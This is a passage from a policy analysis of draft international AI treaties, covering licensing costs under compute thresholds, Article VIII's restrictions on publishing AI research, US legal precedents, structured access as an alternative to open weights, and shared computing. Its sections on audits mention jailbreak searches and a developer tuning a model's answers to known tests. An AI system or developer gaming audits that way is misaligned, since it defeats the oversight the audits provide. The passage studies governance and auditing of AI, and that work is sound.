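The case for requiring approval under the MIRI draft is weak at the lower end of the band. A run at the Monitored Threshold costs about $10,000, roughly a third of the price of one H100, so two governments would have to inspect a project that might cost less than the hardware on a researcher's desk. If an application took $20,000 of staff time, that would be 4 percent of the cost of the university's $500,000 run and 2 percent of the cost of a company's $1 million run at the top of the band, but twice the cost of the smallest run that needs approval. Delay adds to the burden, because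 a doctoral student on a three-year grant has less time to wait than a company does.

The reply works much better for Aguirre's reporting rule. At MIRI's price, 10^25 FLOP costs around $10 million, so the cost of a quarterly report would be negligible. The reply works less well for his tiers, because they depend on capability and a cheap model can be very capable. As training becomes more efficient, more small developers would have to prepare safety cases designed for large companies.

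Under the MIRI draft, large companies would also gain less from approval than they usually do from licensing. In most licensed industries, a company that can afford the process can sell something its smaller rivals cannot. Under the draft, nobody could train above 10^24 FLOP without a carve-out, so an approved company would have the same limit as an approved university, though it could afford more training runs and more lawyers.

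An applicant's nationality might matter more than its size. An American or Chinese applicant's own government would supply one of the two inspectors and could argue the applicant's case directly with the other power. A university in Brazil or Kenya would depend on two foreign governments, and either could turn it down for reasons unrelated to safety.

The objection is strongest against licences whose conditions only a closed developer can meet. RT-3 is the clearest example, because a large company could install a killswitch and keep control of its model, while an open developer could not, however much money it had. Aguirre hopes the threat of liability will persuade companies not to build such systems until they can make them safe, in which case nobody would hold an RT-3 licence for some time. But if a few companies did qualify, they would be the only legal suppliers of the most capable AI,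 which is what Howard feared from licensing. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), a short critique written for a ControlAI policy sprint, also found that the plan's licensing framework lacked equity.

The cost problem is easier to reduce than the control problem. If the MIRI draft included a fast track like ControlAI's, inspectors could examine the university's first run in full and automatically approve later runs of a similar size that used the same code and public data. The fast track would have to exclude further training of the same model, or a group could use a series of automatic approvals to get past the cap. Since the methods would already be on the whitelist, repeating them on a new model would add little to what the first run had shown was possible. Small laboratories would benefit most, because they could reuse one full application.

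## Which research may be done and published

Developers who get approval for a training run under the MIRI draft may use only techniques that the CTB has already listed. Article VIII restricts research into better techniques, however little compute the research uses. Someone who tests a new algorithm on a gaming computer uses far less than 10^22 FLOP, so they don't need permission to train, but Article VIII could still make it illegal to do the research or publish the result.

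### What Article VIII restricts

The article applies to research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues list four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- distributed or decentralised training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the training thresholds
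- better ways to make AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Paragraph 2 permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks, provided it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A program that predicts the strength of alloys would easily meet this condition. A better way to train language models on medical notes might not, since the same method would probably work on any other text.

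A Research Controls division inside the CTB would sort Restricted Research into two classes. Countries would monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it, while Banned Research would be illegal throughout the coalition. Paragraph 4 also forbids member states to assist or share Banned Research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues say the list is long to stop people from evading the ban by splitting a project between countries. They intend each state to prevent these activities within its borders, so the rule would cover a professor's lecture or a website that stores code.

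The publishing ban covers only Banned Research. A group doing Controlled Research could apparently publish its results, although the article leaves open whether the division must review them first. Whether work can be published therefore depends largely on its class, but the draft contains no test for telling the two classes apart. The division would decide what belongs in each class and could change this later. Researchers could ask how their work was classified, but the article sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal.

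The article and its commentary also differ on small improvements. The article covers methods that would "dramatically" reduce computation, while the commentary describes a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, including better algorithms for running finished models. An open-source contribution that saves 3 percent of the computation would be legal under the article's wording but illegal under the commentary's. Fifty such savings would together cut the computation by almost four-fifths, which gives the drafters a reason to cover them.

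### Why open developers have more at stake

Article VIII would apply to companies with closed models too, but a ban on publishing would affect them little because they already keep many of their methods secret. Open projects exist largely to publish. Along with weights, they share training code, optimisers, recipes for filtering data and software that lets many small sites train one model together. Many of the people who write this software never train a large model themselves, so Article VIII could end their work even though the FLOP thresholds would hardly affect them.

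A ban could also preserve the companies' lead in methods. If the CTB put a company's unpublished technique on the approved list, the company could keep using it, while an outsider who discovered it independently might not be allowed to publish it. The draft does not specify whether the list would be public. If it were, open developers would benefit, because a company would have to disclose any secret method it wanted to use above 10^22 FLOP.

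Article IX would require each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental restricted discoveries. A company laboratory could use this fairly easily, since only a few colleagues would have seen the discovery. But open-source developers often post code, test results and discussion from the first day, so there could be copies all over the world by the time anyone noticed that an experiment had worked unusually well. To be safe, a project near the restricted topics would have to work in private until it had a ruling, which would shut out many of the volunteers it relies on.

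The ban on hosting also covers code published before the agreement, and hosting sites already hold many training methods. The approved list would presumably protect the common ones. Removing the rest would accomplish little because, as with published models, people could keep and share the copies they already have.

### Five kinds of open project

The Research Controls division does not exist, so any classification of real projects is guesswork. The table compares the MIRI draft with *Article VIII* of its earlier, more restrictive version, the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty on the book's website.

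| Kind of open project | Example | MIRI draft | Website version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models for one science or industry | OpenFold | Permitted | Probably permitted, without an explicit exemption |
| Fully open language models | OLMo 2 | Probably controlled | Controlled or banned |
| Optimisers and training recipes | Muon | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| Decentralised training | INTELLECT-1 | Probably banned | Probably banned |
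| Software for running models cheaply | llama.cpp | Unclear | Controlled or banned |

OpenFold is a public rebuild of AlphaFold that includes the training code. It predicts protein shapes and can do little else, so it fits the exemption for applied research. The website version has no such exemption, but its list of restricted research mainly covers methods for creating frontier models, and a protein project would rarely produce such a model.

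Training OLMo 2 with listed techniques would not be research into better techniques. But Ai2 also publishes what it learned, and the models' efficiency is evidence of a better training method. If officials considered the gain modest, they would probably class the work as controlled, and Ai2 could keep publishing under review. If they considered it large, sharing the paper and code could become illegal, while sharing the weights would remain legal.

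Muon is an optimiser that its developers released as open code in 2024. It came partly out of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Projects like this are close to the main kind of research that Scher and colleagues want to stop. The small scale of the original experiments would be a poor defence, since the method also worked at a very large scale.

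In 2024, several groups jointly trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, on machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, so it would need approval even if its method were legal. Article VIII names decentralised training because inspectors rely on finding large concentrations of chips. Its wording might leave room for narrow uses, such as hospitals jointly training a model to read scans without pooling their patients' records, but it leaves little for volunteers who want to build a general language model.

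People use llama.cpp to run language models on ordinary computers, usually in compressed form. It does not train anything, so the MIRI draft's article seems to permit work on it, but the commentary would restrict better algorithms for running models. The website version is clearer, restricting improvements in the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use". It also restricts training methods optimised for consumer hardware, which would include better ways to fine-tune a model on a gaming card. The MIRI draft mentions research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently only as something officials might restrict later.

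Neither version lists research into how models work internally, which many academics do with open weights. That research could still become restricted if it showed people how to train better models.

### Checking on researchers

Under Article IX, each country would assign an agency to stay in touch with people who work near the restricted topics, explain the rules to them and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in selected organisations, including former AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and think it may be feasible to track a significant fraction of leading researchers.

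The estimate starts from the 2,708 contributors named in publications about six models. Four of these models, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, have open weights and account for 1,103 of the names. Anthropic and xAI publish too little for anyone to count their staff this way. Open developers who sign their papers would therefore be easier to monitor than people at more secretive companies.

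Volunteers would be much harder to track. They may work under pseudonyms, in many countries, with no employer to report a change of job. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had 8 million users in April 2025. Very few of them could advance frontier AI, but an agency would have trouble telling from outside which ones could.

Scher acknowledged in his August 2025 talk that it is hard to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work. The MIRI draft's commentary concedes that a few people exploring a different approach to AI on common hardware might escape notice. For such cases the drafters rely mostly on deterrence, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They expect that penalties may have to be severe, and suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They would also use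 money, following the example of a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. That might work for the staff of a closed laboratory, but it is less clear what to offer someone who writes optimisers unpaid in their spare time.

### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend it as a practical necessity. AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so a treaty that limited only computation would let capabilities keep rising through algorithms until inspectors had to monitor home computers. They also point out that people learn from far less data than current models need, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible.

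The argument is hard to fault if the treaty must hold for decades, but an open developer who rejects that premise has no reason to accept the research ban. Even a developer who accepts it can doubt that the ban would work. If law-abiding open researchers stopped publishing and a few secretive groups carried on, officials would lose their best source of information about what small training runs can achieve. The MIRI draft partly replaces that source with tests of models from approved runs, which Scher and colleagues expect to keep the CTB only somewhat up to date. They would answer that public research also informs everyone else, including anyone who wants to break the rules. They concede that much AI development now happens in public, but still expect legal restrictions to hamper rule-breakers greatly.

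MIRI's 2026 guide calls limits on large training runs "a solid start" on their own. Governments could therefore sign the training limits first and add research restrictions only if algorithms began to undermine those limits. Open-source developers would probably prefer that order. The drafters have a reason not to wait, since a major invention could arrive with little warning and a ban would be too late once its inventors had published it. In the MIRI draft's staged plan, the two countries negotiate both sets of limits at the same stage.

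### Research in the other drafts

The other drafts mainly regulate computation and finished systems. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, publishing a better training method does not break the cap, but it may lead to a lower cap for everyone. This helps people who develop methods and hurts people who train or keep models, which is roughly the opposite of the MIRI draft's effect.

Aguirre's tiers would not stop anyone from describing a more efficient training method, though the inventor's next model might need a safety case. The condition in *A Narrow Path* that AIs should not improve other AIs concerns research by machines more than research by people. It could still affect open projects that use a language model to write training code, depending on how regulators read it. Scholefield and colleagues would have safety institutes pause the development of particular models above a threshold,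 which is also far from a ban on presenting research.

### Atomic secrets

Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting information. The act created a category called restricted data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no government contract. It stays secret until officials decide that publishing it would do no harm. Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that companies could build a civilian nuclear industry.

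*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study by Alex Mark and the MIRI draft's Aaron Scher, traces this kind of secrecy to physicists. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Leo Szilard and others held back several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. This is a good example of withheld research slowing a rival. But the physicists acted before the result was public, while much of what anyone needs to train a language model has been on the internet for years.

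Building an atomic bomb takes rare materials and very large factories as well as a design, so a leaked design isn't enough. Control of chips gives an AI treaty a similar safeguard. Scher and colleagues most fear research that would make large numbers of chips unnecessary, so they treat some algorithms as more sensitive than ordinary engineering.

Only one court has directly addressed the born-secret rule. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, and a district judge blocked publication. Then a newspaper published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional.

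### Encryption code after 1996

The other main precedent, US export controls on encryption, is closer to open-source software. Until 1996, these controls classed encryption software as a weapon, so sending it abroad required a State Department licence. Scher and colleagues cite them as an existing way to contain technical knowledge.

The licensing rules worked badly for source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as an academic project and wanted to publish a paper and the code. He told the court that the rules left him unable to teach the method, present it at conferences or post it online. Article VIII would forbid much the same activities for Banned Research. A district court agreed in 1996 that his code was a form of speech. An appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but, as Mark and Scher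 note, did not extend the protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads.

In 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. People still needed a licence to post source code on the internet, although they could export the same code printed in a book. The restriction on open source code largely ended in January 2000, when the Commerce Department let people publish it without a licence as long as they told the government where it was. By then the appeals court had withdrawn its ruling for Bernstein in order to rehear the case, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

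The US encryption export controls had most trouble containing publicly available source code, which is an awkward precedent for the drafters. But the government gave up partly because foreign companies were selling strong encryption anyway, and American firms were losing customers to them. That reason would be much weaker under a treaty that included China and most other countries.

Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that current American controls on AI software cover only a few niche products with closed weights. She argues that many broader controls on software would be ineffective. The export law of 2018 requires officials to consider whether foreigners are developing the same technology and whether a control would limit its spread. Both are reasons against controlling methods that researchers everywhere already share.

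Scher and colleagues also mention "deemed exports", a rule that treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. The rule suits a company that can check its employees' nationality, but an open project with a public discussion forum shares its work with everyone and could comply only by ceasing to be open.

### Publishing research under American law

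A treaty cannot override the First Amendment's protection of free speech, so any American law that carried out Article VIII would have to survive in court. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses them number by number. If so, American law would be almost the reverse of the MIRI draft, which restricts publishing methods but has no rule on publishing weights.

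A law against publishing research would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents about the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher draw from the case the test of whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated such damage from AI, and that a classification scheme would need hard evidence to survive in court. The government would have a very weak case against a paper on a slightly faster optimiser, since any catastrophe would depend on many later steps by other people.

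Working code has less legal protection than a paper. American courts treat software as partly expression and partly a tool, and have upheld limits on programs that break copy protection and on files for making untraceable guns. A government could argue that it was regulating what a training library does when someone runs it. Courts are more lenient with rules that don't depend on the content of speech, but Article VIII restricts research based on its subject, so a judge could easily find that it targets content. The government would then have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

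The drafters' best precedent may be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted only to teach them law and peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. The ruling therefore helps defend a law that restricts teaching to prevent future dangers. However, the ban concerned help to particular organisations, while Article VIII would cover a lecture to anyone.

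Licensing would be easier to defend than a ban. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that American courts expect when officials decide in advance who may speak: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. Congress could write these into the national law, although Article VIII requires none of them. It would also have to give an agency the power to act, since none has it now.

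The agency would then have to update its rules as the treaty changed, including after the Director-General's thirty-day emergency changes to the boundaries of restricted research. By Mark and Scher's figures, an important American regulation can take seven to eight months, not counting the time to write it: up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. There are exceptions for foreign affairs and emergencies, and Congress could add others. Without an exception, an emergency restriction could lapse before it took effect in the United States.

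## Access to closed models in place of open weights

During a halt, the strongest models would probably be closed ones that companies had trained before it began. Researchers and businesses could still use them through the companies' services. Drafters can therefore tell open-source critics that most people can get what they need from a model without having its weights.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name and defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer designs to prevent the user from causing harm with the system or evading its restrictions by modifying or copying it. Some controls determine who may use the model and for what. Others prevent users from retraining the model or building their own version, which would let them remove the limits on use. When OpenAI first sold access to its language model GPT-3, for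 example, it let customers extract keywords from a text, forbade spam, and decided case by case whether to allow programs that wrote social media posts.

Shevlane doubted that developers could get the same result by publishing part of a model. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, by releasing it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but people who found a substitute online could use it fully. A developer can also close a user's account, but it can't take back what it has published.

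### Grades of access

The most common grade of access is chat or API use. An API lets a customer's software send prompts to the model, so a researcher can run thousands of tests automatically. Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends training examples, and the company trains a copy of the model that stays on its servers.

Other researchers need to study the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a prompt, or its gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result. A company can let vetted researchers do this remotely. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could upload an analysis program, and the developer would run it and send back the results. At the deepest level of access, researchers work with the weights on the company's premises or at another secure site, and leave without a copy.

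*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes which methods each kind of access permits. Auditors who see only a model's answers can run standard tests and search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat its safeguards. They cannot use gradients to find weaknesses or trace the mechanism behind a bad answer. But if a company lets researchers run any computation on a model without copying its weights, they can examine it in every way they could examine a downloaded model. This is the best technical argument for structured access, although it doesn't show that companies offer access of this kind.

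| Access | Research it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | Tests of abilities and behaviour, searches for jailbreaks | Fine-tuning, study of the model's internals |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Searches for hidden abilities, effects of further training | Study of the model's internals |
| Internals through a service | Attacks that use gradients, study of how the model works | Copying the weights |
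| On-site access to weights | All of the above | Taking the model away |
| Downloaded weights | All of the above, without permission | Training data and code, if the developer keeps them secret |

A company could also show outside researchers its training data, documentation and internal test results. Someone who downloads an open-weight model whose training data is secret, such as DeepSeek-R1, does not get these, so an auditor inside a closed company might learn more about a model's origins. With open-source AI such as OLMo 2, everyone gets that information.

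### What the drafts provide

Scher and colleagues write that their agreement would preserve access to current, safe AI applications, and the preamble to the MIRI draft repeats this aim in general terms. Companies would therefore be free to continue their existing services and to set the prices, conditions and depth of access. The draft gives officials deeper access by allowing the CTB to request checkpoints and test finished models.

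Scher and colleagues also treat access as an inducement to join the agreement. They suggest offering countries security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, while Article I would deny non-members any AI activity that needs international supervision. A researcher's access could therefore depend on whether their government had signed.

If companies offered fine-tuning during a halt, the MIRI draft's limits on post-training would apply to it. A company would have to measure the compute used by its customers' jobs and get approval for any job above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could check this much more easily at one company's data centre than on thousands of small clusters, which gives officials a reason to prefer closed services to open weights.

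The mandatory audits proposed by Aguirre and by Scholefield and colleagues, like PauseAI's pre-deployment evaluations, would give access to people checking whether a developer has followed the rules. None of the drafts appears to give university researchers a right to examine a closed model for their own research.

Structured access can replace open weights only under draft treaties that let companies keep running models they have already trained. Miotti's treaty does not allow this for the strongest models.

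A treaty could fill the gap by making researcher access a condition of running a model above the Strict Threshold. Shevlane suggested that governments could require developers to allow outsiders a minimum level of study. The weights would stay private, so the drafters would have less reason to resist this than to resist publication. Companies would probably object that researchers might learn their trade secrets.

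### Research on a company's terms

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined how AI safety researchers had accessed the models they studied. They collected 66 papers published since 2020, starting with papers from five AI organisations and adding others that cited them.

| Research area | Authors' own model | API only | Open-source model | Mixture |
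|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as users want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No alignment or interpretability paper in the sample relied on an API alone. Of the 18 papers by academics without industry co-authors, ten used open models and five used an API. Bucknall and Trager's selection method skewed the sample towards industry, and the APIs of the time allowed little beyond sending prompts and reading replies. Still, the sample shows how much university research depended on open models when companies decided what other access to provide.

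Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access influenced which projects they took on, and one had to drop any project that required fine-tuning a model when this was not practical. Eight complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that the model had never had such training.

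The interviews also offer some support for structured access. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, and most of the seven thought even the best open models were too weak for studying them. For such work, querying a strong closed model can be more useful than having full control of a weaker open one, and this would remain true during a halt.

Access has improved since 2023, but slowly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, AL1, evaluators can question the model, and the company may let them see the model's written reasoning or test a version without safeguards. AL2 adds fine-tuning and some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. AL3 adds full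 access to activations and gradients. The paper matches these levels, in order, to the terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most interpretability researchers need AL3 access, which on this scale is still beyond the state of the art.

Evaluators also have little time. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they may miss dangerous abilities. Evaluators may also get limited information. When the evaluation organisation METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI did not show METR its own results but confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict them.

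Companies have reasons to limit access to their closed models. An evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and a leaked record of successful attacks would help criminals. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix that relates types of access to security risks, and recommends time-limited access. The study covers only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers.

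Charnock and colleagues took many of the more advanced methods on their list from experiments on open-weight models. Researchers could try ways of attacking and probing these models because they didn't need anyone's approval. If structured access replaced open weights entirely, auditors would have to develop new methods on the systems they were auditing, with the owner's permission. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows how auditors will test a model can change its answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

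Some advocates of openness want open models and also structured access to closed ones. Mozilla organised the 2023 joint statement on openness, and its report *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends stable model versions, faster appeals for researchers whose accounts companies restrict, and a structured access programme with an independent mediator. The mediator would most help researchers whose findings might embarrass the company.

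### Opening weights by degrees

*Beyond the Binary*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a middle course between a ban and free release. Developers would open a model only as far as they could show was safe. The recommendations imply four outcomes, though the paper does not number its tiers or attach figures to them.

| Outcome | What someone has to show |
|---|---|
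| Anyone can download the weights | Credible evidence that the developer and others can manage the risks |
| Approved researchers can download them | A clear scientific benefit from a model above the safety threshold, plus the researchers' credentials and security |
| Researchers use the model in a sandbox without getting the weights | Less than for a download, though the centre gives no exact test |
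| No open release | Nothing would be enough while the model's risks exceeded what any safe tier allowed |

The centre expects most models to stay in the first row, including many that people can already download. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons, and would test models against particular threats. The centre cites the UK institute's safety cases as an example of how a developer might present the evidence. Until the institutes set the thresholds, a developer cannot tell which outcome to expect.

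Companies currently make these decisions separately. Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. According to the centre, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone can download, beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure what Anthropic's tests measure, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But if only cautious companies observe a threshold, users who want a dangerous model can get it from someone else, which is an argument for putting the tiers in an international agreement.

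Downloads for approved researchers are the weakest tier. The centre's precedents for this are medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give data only to vetted users. If an approved researcher leaked a model, anyone could get it. A sandbox avoids this because the weights never leave it, but that makes it a form of structured access, with the same drawbacks for users.

The tiers could still improve the MIRI draft, which does not stop a company from publishing a closed model trained before the halt or encourage it to let scientists study one. A tiered rule could prevent publication and require the company to provide a sandbox. Researchers would then have access to the best existing models, though open developers would lose a possible source of stronger ones.

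### Where a service falls short

Structured access does little for a hospital that runs an open model to keep its records private. Use controls work because the developer can see what users are doing. Shevlane notes that there are ways to monitor use while protecting privacy, but the hospital would still have to send patients' notes to a company or trust a system the company operates.

A service also limits how customers can modify and run the model. They can usually fine-tune it only by the methods the company offers, and cannot merge it with another model, shrink it to fit a cheaper computer or run it offline. Encrypted weights could let some users run the model offline. Shevlane describes methods that make a model on the user's own machine work only with a secret key, but the developer would control the key.

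Losing access to a model is a problem for scientists as well as businesses. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that companies often withdraw older models even though researchers still benefit from studying them. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies keep old versions available to researchers. A halt would make this easier because companies would have fewer stronger models to replace old ones, but a company could still close a service that lost money.

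Structured access also costs small developers more than publishing weights does. A university that posts weights can leave the downloads to a hosting site, while one that offers controlled access has to run servers, check users and watch for misuse for as long as the model is in use. Shevlane suggested a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. This would spread the cost but give one organisation a great deal of control.

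### Access limited or withdrawn in 2026

Three events in 2026 show how access can change for reasons unrelated to the user's conduct. In the first, developers themselves restricted their models' strongest abilities. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to a selected group, including organisations that used it to find and fix flaws in their own software, and widened the group at the start of June. OpenAI set up special access to GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity specialists. In September it announced that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The companies said they wanted to prevent misuse, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

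The second restriction came from the US government. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, the commerce secretary ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The government cited national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak. Anthropic cut off all customers, including Americans, to avoid complications in complying. Businesses that had begun using Fable 5 that week lost access through no fault of their own. Anthropic later released an updated version, Fable 5.1 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026).

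The third case was commercial. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed date of 12 November. The cause was SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor, not a safety problem with the tool. SpaceX's own Grok models compete with OpenAI's. Cursor's users, who had no part in the sale, stand to lose OpenAI's models in the tool.

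A government could outlaw gpt-oss-120b, but neither Washington nor OpenAI could switch it off on a user's own server. These cases strongly support the independence objection, although the first also supports the drafters. If a model is so dangerous that its users must be vetted, publishing its weights would make it available to everyone the company had turned away.

### Who decides

In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that there are good reasons for tiers and vetted access. She is concerned about who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are refused. She argues that decisions about access are moving out of ordinary politics and into national security, where a few officials and companies make them in private.

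Her main example is an American executive order from early June 2026, which set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine certain models before anyone else. The threshold for coverage is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently. She contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly states the legal grounds on which regulators can demand information or access for an evaluation. Both give a government access to companies' models, but a company or citizen in Europe can read the rule and argue that an official has broken it.

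Hurel expects restrictions to push other countries towards open weights. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and governments and companies in Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East are backing models of their own. She proposes that governments and companies publish shared definitions of each level of access, criteria for review, and time limits. Standards bodies are slow, so she would start with minimum rules on disclosure and formalise the rest later.

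Shevlane had answered part of the concentration objection four years earlier. He argued that publishing weights gives each user the freedom to use the model but no power over how others use it. In his view, people who want a say in how society uses AI would do better with regulated access, because a public body could set the terms. He also doubted that open release would mostly help the weak, since employers can use surveillance software on staff far more easily than staff can use it on them.

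Regulated access is a good answer to someone who wants collective control of AI. It is less convincing to a user who mainly wants nobody to have the power to take their model away. It can limit a company's discretion, but the regulator then has that power, as Anthropic's customers found in June. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests letting a neutral third party decide which uses are permitted. This could protect users from a commercial dispute like the one over Cursor, but it would protect them from a government only if the government agreed to be bound by the third party's decisions.

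Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced closed models, could each veto the outcome of a dispute about lost access. At present a country that loses access to a closed model can wait for open developers to catch up. During a halt it would have only the open models already in circulation and whatever its own developers could train below 10^24 FLOP.

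## Shared computing and joint laboratories

During a halt, a country or university that wanted to train its own model would need chips as well as permission. The draft agreements and a few related plans offer computing in three ways. Owners whose chips had to move to monitored sites could keep using them remotely, member countries could draw on pooled resources, and one international laboratory could train models that would be illegal for anyone else to train.

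The MIRI draft provides for remote use and mentions pooling. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) goes further on sharing. It proposes an agreement in which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an exempt laboratory.

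| | Relocated chips (MIRI draft) | Pooled resources (MIRI draft) | Benefit-sharing (*Chips for Peace*) | Exempt laboratory (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | The owner | Member countries | Member countries, especially poorer ones | Vetted scientists |
| For what | Permitted work, such as running existing models | Not specified | Mostly using and adapting models | Training above the cap, safety research |
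| Who allocates it | The owner, within the CTB's limits | Not specified | Members would negotiate | The consortium |
| What users could publish | Anything legal | Not specified | Not specified, but controls on the riskiest weights | Results after vetting, with no provision for weights |
| Money | Optional compensation | No commitment | Duty on the main beneficiaries, no amount | "Collective" support, no amount |

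### Remote use of relocated chips

The MIRI draft would leave chips in private ownership. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are once inspectors had secured them. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of secure facilities, and their owners would log in remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. The comparison suits companies that rent most of their computing, but many people buy their own chips to avoid the cloud. A hospital whose cluster had to move would have to send its records to a building that foreign inspectors can enter.

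A university department with three servers of eight H100s each, costing about $750,000 at the draft's prices, would be one server over the exempt limit. It could not get back under the limit by lending a server to another campus, because Article V forbids splitting up or reassigning chips to escape the rule. All 24 chips would have to be moved. The CTB would need 14 days' notice of the move and would have to approve it, and inspectors could watch. If a chip later broke, the department would need the CTB's permission to sell it for parts.

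University supercomputers often run climate models or physics simulations alongside AI. Under Article V, states should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the chips are doing. If applied strictly, the rule would separate the AI chips from the machines that prepare their data. Scher and colleagues accept that this may cause more inconvenience than it saves, and call the separation useful but not strictly necessary.

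The timetable is inconsistent. Article V gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster over the limit, but the more detailed schedule in an appendix covers clusters of more than 100 H100s by day 100 and the rest only by the second year. Owners would have to report their clusters on the first day, so a department that complied could still be waiting for instructions long afterwards. Some countries might also have to build new data centres to hold the chips, and the draft doesn't specify whether owners could use their chips in the meantime.

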